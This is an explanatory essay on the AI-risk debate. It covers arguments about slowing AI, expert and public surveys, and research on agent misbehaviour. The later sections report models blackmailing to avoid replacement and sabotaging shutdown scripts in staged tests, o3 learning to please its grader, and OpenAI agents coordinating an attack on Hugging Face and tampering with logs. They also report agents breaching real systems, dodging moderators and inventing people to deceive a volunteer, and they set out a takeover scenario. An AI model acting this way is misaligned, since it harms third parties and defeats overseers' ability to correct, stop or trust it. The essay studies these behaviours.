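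Warnings can also help companies unintentionally. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who said human-level AI was imminent gave its developers free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to national survival. He fears that governments will now use unreliable systems in war. If he is right, those who want to slow AI down should change how they talk about it.

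The argument from self-interest is about whom to trust, and it applies to the sceptics as well. LeCun's company is selling an alternative to language models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes a slowdown, and AI companies would buy fewer of Nvidia's chips if one happened. Listeners have good reason to discount what all of them say, but doing so does not change the size of the risk.

### What delay would cost

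President Trump has two objections to a slowdown. He calls the idea that AI could destroy the world a "hoax", comparing it to warnings about climate change but offering no evidence about AI. He also says that slowing down would give China an advantage, which could be true even if the danger were real. Huang took Trump's side at a conference two days after Amodei's essay, telling the president by phone, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

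Accelerationists add that delay postpones cures and wealth. That loss could be large, but it has to be weighed against the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI prevented every one of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a five-month delay would lead to 25 million deaths, or about 0.3% of everyone alive. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points. To oppose delay on these grounds, accelerationists have to show that the risk is tiny or that waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it.

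Some sceptics argue that waiting would achieve little. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, says "the genie's out of the bottle" because models that anyone can download are already capable of dangerous behaviour. The investor Gene Munster expects competition to limit any slowdown to the equivalent of easing from 200 miles per hour to 195. Munster is predicting what companies will do if left to themselves, and supporters of a binding agreement would see that as a reason to have one.

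Competition with China is the most serious of these objections, because a slowdown by careful developers could let less careful ones take the lead. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Alexander's answer that the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power and that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He argues that export controls on chips matter far more, since the American advantage could range from 1.7 to 30 times depending on what the government allows. He also finds it inconsistent to oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting chip sales to it. This criticism applies to Huang, who has pressed for permission to sell Nvidia's chips there.

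Alexander's figures answer the complaint that testing and audits would lose the race well, but they are less useful for defending a slowdown, which adds delay as well as expense. Narayanan and Kapoor put the best open models only months behind the best closed ones, and a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of that lead. The objection is therefore strong against a proposal for the United States to slow down alone, but weak against an agreement that China also keeps.

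## How many experts hold which view, and where they part

Most of the people quoted so far are well known, and well-known people in this debate tend to hold firm views. Surveys give a better idea of what other researchers think, although the results depend heavily on who answers and exactly how the questions are worded.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, the team emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

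The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the result Alexander cited, and 26% gave at least 25%.

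The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. If five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 55%, the median is 10% but the mean is 18.2%, mostly because of the last answer. The median therefore better describes a typical researcher, while the mean reflects a sizeable group who are much more worried.

Researchers who take the risk seriously don't necessarily want to slow AI development. AI Impacts asked respondents what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Some 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Even that group may not support a moratorium, since the question didn't ask about a ban. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

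Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought AI making false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. These results are compatible, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

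### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts assigns each respondent at random to one version of the extinction question. For the 2023 round, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean of 14.4% for the version with a limit of 100 years. Those means are close, but a third version, which covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general version. A catastrophe from loss of control is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than AI catastrophe in general. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but describing a specific danger seems to make it feel more probable.

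Forecast dates are even more sensitive. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2059 in the 2022 survey. The date then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. Between 2016 and 2024, the date moved 19 years earlier and eight years passed, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

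When AI Impacts instead asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 answer for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. The team does not know why the two answers differ so much. Changes between survey rounds are still informative because the questions stayed nearly the same, but the 2042 date is too unreliable to plan around.

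### Who answered, and when

With a 10% response rate, the results could be heavily biased. If everyone who didn't respond thought the risk was negligible, only about 4% of those invited would put it at 10% or more, instead of 51%. Self-selection can have large effects. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%.

Grace's team has good reasons to think its sample is much less skewed. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mainly discusses the 2023 round, Grace explains that the invitation mentions only the future of AI progress and that respondents are paid. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the extinction questions. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone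 else. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to raise an alarm.

That check deals with activists, but researchers at frontier companies are probably still underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, but how their optimism would affect their views on risk is less clear.

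The results were also old when they appeared. Researchers answered in December 2024, 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and almost two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Newer evidence is limited. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account, reports that nearly 40% wanted the development of the most advanced systems slowed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted it slowed or stopped. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. This suggests more support for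 slowing down than in 2024, but the evidence is weak because the survey asked a different question and had so few respondents.

### Tool or agent

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find out which beliefs underlie experts' disagreement about existential risk. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

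| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
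| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives toward self-preservation and wanted more caution. The first cluster roughly matches the position of Narayanan and Kapoor, and the second roughly matches MIRI's.

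These are tendencies, though, not two separate camps. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% but often hears estimates of 50% could sensibly hold both views.

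In the table, safety researchers and academics differ by only 0.36 points on whether advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation, but by 1.64 points on whether people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Many academics apparently accept that an AI may develop such drives but still expect people to be able to turn it off. The sample includes only about ten safety researchers, so the exact gaps are unreliable, but the second is much larger than the first.

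Field's more controversial finding is that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Another 21% knew it well or fairly well, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

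Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship on the subject. Field's experiment also gives the explanation little support. Respondents read one of four randomly chosen passages, three of them warnings about technology, and their views barely changed. A short passage is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a warning by Stuart Russell should have changed views more than an ordinary news story did.

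### Weeks of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. Its 2022 tournament had found that specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, disagreed widely about threats to humanity. For a follow-up study published in 2024, it recruited 22 participants who disagreed about AI. Those in the concerned group were specialists, and those in the sceptical group were mostly superforecasters. Over several weeks they read each other's arguments, debated them and made forecasts.

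Neither group moved substantially toward the other. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, more than 150 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Both groups were informed and had spent weeks on the question together, so it is hard to blame the wider dispute on people not listening.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their overall view. A useful crux had to be answerable by 2030. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI agent could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute then calculated how much each answer would shift each group's view, weighted by how likely the group thought that answer was. Even one of the strongest cruxes was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point out of 20.

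Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% decides that such a finding would make it ten times as likely. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.2%, still far below 20%. A concerned forecaster who already expected the finding would hardly change their estimate. Events before 2030 could settle much only if the two sides disagreed about what those events would be, and most of their disagreement was about what happens later.

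The two groups were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe effects within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but doubted that it would cause an existential catastrophe within the lifetimes of today's children.

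The study included only 22 people, too few to represent any wider group, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. They also argued in 2023, when agents were too weak to provide much evidence.

### A panel that returns to the question

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is larger and more current. Since mid-2025 it has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry, alongside 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts agreed with each other, the forecasts would still cover a wide range.

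One of the panel's first questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, caused a dispute. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Critics complained that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs lasting eight hours, and panelists could not choose "none of these". A member of the research team replied that panelists only had to say which scenario would match reality best, so anything slower belonged in the slow category.

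A second complaint, which was harder to answer, was that the institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is certain that progress will be patchy, and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid, would answer 23% while seeing no chance of unmistakably rapid progress. An expert who sees a 23% chance of a leap so obvious that everyone will vote for it, and otherwise expects no votes for it, could give the same answer. The institute revised its report to describe the figures as expected votes. The error affects only this question, but it mattered because many readers wanted the probability that the figure seemed to provide.

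In spring 2026 the panel again rated AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, with a median date of 2050 if that happened. AGI here means AI that outperforms top professionals at most desk work in every sector. This standard is easier to meet than AI Impacts' because it excludes physical work, yet the experts' date is eight years later. Superforecasters gave lower impact ratings than experts but an earlier AGI date, 2047.

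### Odds of a catastrophe

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026, to forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. It asked for separate forecasts depending on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work.

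| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The speed of progress therefore matters a great deal, but it is not the only factor. Even if convinced that progress would be rapid, the median expert would give a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. MIRI and its critics have a similar disagreement over whether people will learn from early failures in time.

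The panel does expect smaller disasters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

The panel's 5% for 2100 and AI Impacts' 10% are not directly comparable because they describe different events. AI Impacts' figure covers a permanent loss of power, even a bloodless one, but not a disaster that killed a billion people if the survivors recovered. The panel's figure covers the second event but not the first, and it has a deadline. Even specialists often compare such figures carelessly. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets the panel's numbers beside a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Amodei, whose figure was not specifically for extinction.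 The same post introduces forecasts by leading AI models, whose median for the panel's type of catastrophe was 6% by 2050, three times the experts' figure.

Experts can give much higher numbers when asked about risks one at a time. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The LEAP forecasts imply a chance nearer 16% by 2031, even though they use the same financial threshold and a far lower one for deaths. Overlap between the risks explains part of the difference, but people also tend to give each item on a long list more probability than they would if they had to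 divide a fixed total among the items.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore figures like these when they concern extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 reissue of an older essay, they argue that such estimates are intuitions presented as measurements, because no tested model or method produces them. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

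Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Those who gave it as odds of one in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, had a median of one in 15 million. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.0001%, so on a scale from 0 to 100 they tend to express a small chance as 1% or 5%.

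Grace accepts that the survey figures are rough, but gives two reasons for collecting them. People used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried, and the surveys disproved that. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, whether or not they write down a number. Both points seem right, but the figures are often used to support more than these reasons justify. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers regard catastrophe as a real possibility, but they don't help much in choosing between a policy that makes sense at a 5% risk and one that makes sense only at 20%.

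Public polls are even harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of AI. Yet LEAP's public group put the chance of an AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050 at only 35%, far below the experts' 62%. The samples differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from how people were asked to answer. Some may choose "somewhat likely" because the idea frightens them, but think more carefully about the odds when asked for a percentage for a specific event.

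Portfolio reports that only 17% of US adults in a 2025 Pew survey thought AI would be good for the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. But LEAP's public group predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of forecasts. Much of the public's unease is therefore about what companies and governments will do with fairly ordinary AI, or about change itself, and people can feel it without believing in superintelligence.

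## Whether agents' misbehaviour shows dangerous aims

About half of the people in Severin Field's survey expected advanced AI to develop a drive toward self-preservation. Researchers first tested such expectations by building artificial situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone arranging it. Hardly anybody disputes what the models did in these cases, but people disagree about why they did it and whether the same cause would make a more capable agent dangerous.

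### Blackmail and shutdown in staged tests

"Agentic Misalignment", a study Anthropic published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company. The messages reveal that an executive is about to replace the model, and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Most models still chose blackmail when the researchers gave them no particular goal and the emails described the replacement as sharing the model's priorities.

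The models gave different explanations in their written reasoning. Sometimes they treated survival as important in itself. Sometimes they argued that they had been good for the company, so replacing them must be bad, or they doubted what the emails claimed about the new system. Anthropic suspected a combination of these. The blackmail rates show how models behave in a scenario designed to corner them, with a secret, a deadline and few other options, but they are a poor guide to how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary work.

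Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a less dramatic test. A model solved simple maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues found that, across more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish the task. The rate varied widely between models and depended on how clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Oddly, models were less likely to obey that instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

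Researchers at Google DeepMind then read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that it often mistook the shutdown warning for part of the puzzle. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied every time when the prompt asked for a shutdown only after the last problem. Palisade's own stronger wordings had reduced resistance but not always ended it. But people on both teams came to agree that most of the behaviour comes from a drive to complete the task, not a wish to survive.

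*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes three claims that people tend to conflate: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will, and that some future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Palisade's tests support the first claim, but the argument for a moratorium depends on the third. The paper adds that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

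People disagree about how reassuring it is that a clearer instruction fixed the problem. One argument is that if developers can stop an unwanted behaviour by forbidding it, they might be able to write one general rule, such as "never do anything your developers would object to if they understood it", and put it above every other instruction. The opposing argument is that nobody taught the models to sabotage shutdown scripts. They inferred that being switched off would stop them from finishing their tasks, which is a small-scale example of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. On this view, a model that can reach this conclusion anew in each task doesn't need a lasting wish to survive in order to resist shutdown, and its developers would have to foresee each harmful shortcut to forbid it.

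### Lessons from chimpanzees

Many of these experiments share a weakness with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) makes this comparison. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Such results caused excitement until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only repeated a demand for an orange. Terrace also found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

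Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. Researchers often present a few striking transcripts without showing how common they are. They may leave out a control condition, so nobody can tell which part of the set-up caused the behaviour. Some prompts steer the model towards the behaviour being tested. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered, then called it scheming when the model disabled an oversight mechanism to do so. Describing a model's output as what it "thinks" or "understands" also assumes much of what the experiment is meant to test.

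The criticism is fair for the transcripts that newspapers favoured, but less fair for the shutdown tests as a whole. Palisade ran many trials and varied the wording, and the Google DeepMind experiment was the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. They accept that training can reward the wrong thing and that human writing is full of schemes that models could copy. They don't conclude that models are safe, and they ask for better experiments because the risk might be real.

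Researchers are still tempted to explain models' behaviour in human terms. In 2026, University of California researchers found that models acted to preserve other models, which they called "peer preservation". One explanation they gave to Fortune (2026) was "something resembling AI solidarity". A more ordinary explanation is that the models were repeating a pattern from human writing, in which people often protect each other. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that test, so the result can't show which is correct.

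### A test with two opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment that avoids most of these faults. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether training teaches a model to do what its developers intend or to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that marks its answers. These aims are normally impossible to tell apart, because a good grader rewards what the developers intend.

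In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. Since the copies differed only in their training documents, comparing their behaviour shows how much the grader's supposed wishes matter. No prompt encouraged either copy to misbehave, and "reward-seeking" here refers to the measured difference in behaviour, regardless of what, if anything, the model wants.

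Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. An early version broke the promise in 40% of runs after learning that the grader rewarded completion and in 24% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The 9% is more revealing, because the late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, and it became mostly honest when it learned that honesty scored well.

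Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, though more in some tests than in others. The results changed much less when the researchers set two authorities against each other and neither was the grader, so it is unlikely that o3 had simply become more responsive to all documents. Training a different model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

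OpenAI had not given these versions of o3 any safety training, so a released product might behave better. Trying to please a grader is also very different from seeking power. Højmark and colleagues' measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. The patient, hostile system that MIRI fears would be the second kind. Even the first kind is a problem when nobody is grading or the grader is easy to fool.

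### The attack on Hugging Face

The same month the o3 results appeared, many agents tried extremely hard to satisfy a nonexistent grader.

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that particular flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, some with enough budget to run for days. An estimated 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and the agents that started looking for a way to cheat were usually the ones with these impossible tasks.

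Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the roughly 1,200 agents in unauthorised contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents divided up work, and some coordinated dozens or hundreds of others. When one agent's budget was nearly used up, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task. On July 11 most of the active agents turned their attention to Hugging Face, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the message board at its height, more than 90% joined.

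The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer for their tasks worked. Early reports assumed that they were after the answers, but within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task, and could have submitted it for full marks. They had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and took it to mean that a second check would examine how they had obtained each answer and disqualify cheats. OpenAI wasn't using such a check, but the agents spent much of their later effort trying to get past it.

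Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
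| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was information about the scorer in about 60 of them, and solutions or records in about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting closely, but the first row is so lopsided that moderate errors would not change the conclusion.

Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. A few held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that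 tried. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions, apparently to mislead the automated scorer and only rarely to mislead people.

Several agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, in some cases because the others pressured them. This is hard to reconcile with a drive toward self-preservation. The behaviour might come from training, since OpenAI had taught its agents to work together in some settings, but the investigators had no mandate to find out. Whatever the cause, a group of agents is harder to stop when its members will sacrifice themselves for a shared project than when each looks after itself.

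The agents did modest damage. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 agent actions, most of which achieved nothing. The agents gained administrative access to internal systems, read some of the company's source code and opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models it hosts.

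OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. The attack was over by then. A large share of the agents had stopped at once on July 12, probably because another process ended their runs, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest on July 13.

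The investigators' account is strongest on the scale and sequence of the attack and weaker on the agents' motives. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to get through so much material. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to a short period. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse.

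### Similar incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to search their own records. On July 30, Anthropic revealed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. It later found a fourth case, from January. Each time, the model had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open. A week after Anthropic's disclosure, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after the testing company Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. According to press reports, the model altered the internal systems of an unnamed company. Irregular responded in The News that there had been no escape and no sophisticated hacking.

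After a longer study, Anthropic withdrew its explanation that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. That explanation was based on Claude's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Anthropic had at first described its cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and an open connection does sound like a purely human mistake.

The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in the public library that most Python programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. The model mentioned possible harm more often when there were stronger signs that its surroundings were real, but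 it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier events were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

Anthropic also admitted that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from what it wrote. The same caution applies to Hugging Face, where most of what anyone knows about the agents' motives comes from their written reasoning.

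Two of the other models were easier to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the test covered the company because it had the same name as the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model called off its attack as soon as it realised the target was real, although in most reruns it kept going. Anthropic found no agents working together in its four cases, and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. It searched 481 million transcripts without finding another case as serious, but very few of those runs would have combined a hacking task with an accidental way out, so the search doesn't show that such behaviour is rare when the opportunity arises. In a simulated copy of its own case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its two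 successors did so about 30% of the time.

In two more incidents, agents worked against people, not just software. Fortune (2026) reports that outside researchers discovered OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages in the spring of 2026. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages, an agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity ended abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which had not disclosed the episode. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to persuade a real volunteer to approve harmful code. These cases count as evidence against the idea that agents deceive only automated scorers, though the agents still seem to have been trying to complete tasks.

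### Halfway to a takeover, or a leaky sandbox

Soon after the investigation, Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted many of them.

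Cotra's path from there to a takeover starts with another jump of similar size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. Agents might then try to keep a hidden operation running permanently inside an AI company, which Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of within about six months, by the end of February 2027. The hidden group could then draw in newer and stronger models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company would be handing more of its work to the same agents, until they controlled how it built its next models. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those models, the group could take power by force. The six-month estimate applies only to the first stage, though some readers took it as a prediction of a takeover.

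There is no scale for measuring halfway, so the 50% is best read as alarm from someone who had seen the records. The forecast about ability can be tested soon. It is harder to establish that agents would be inclined to run a permanent hidden operation, which would need an aim that outlasts the task. The July agents wanted to pass a test that would be over within days, and Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from people. Some agents left notes for successors and worked for the benefit of the "collective", which hints at a more lasting aim, but the collective's purpose was still to pass the test. Amodei's warning about a swarm taking over the internet does not depend on such an aim, because a swarm could do that much damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

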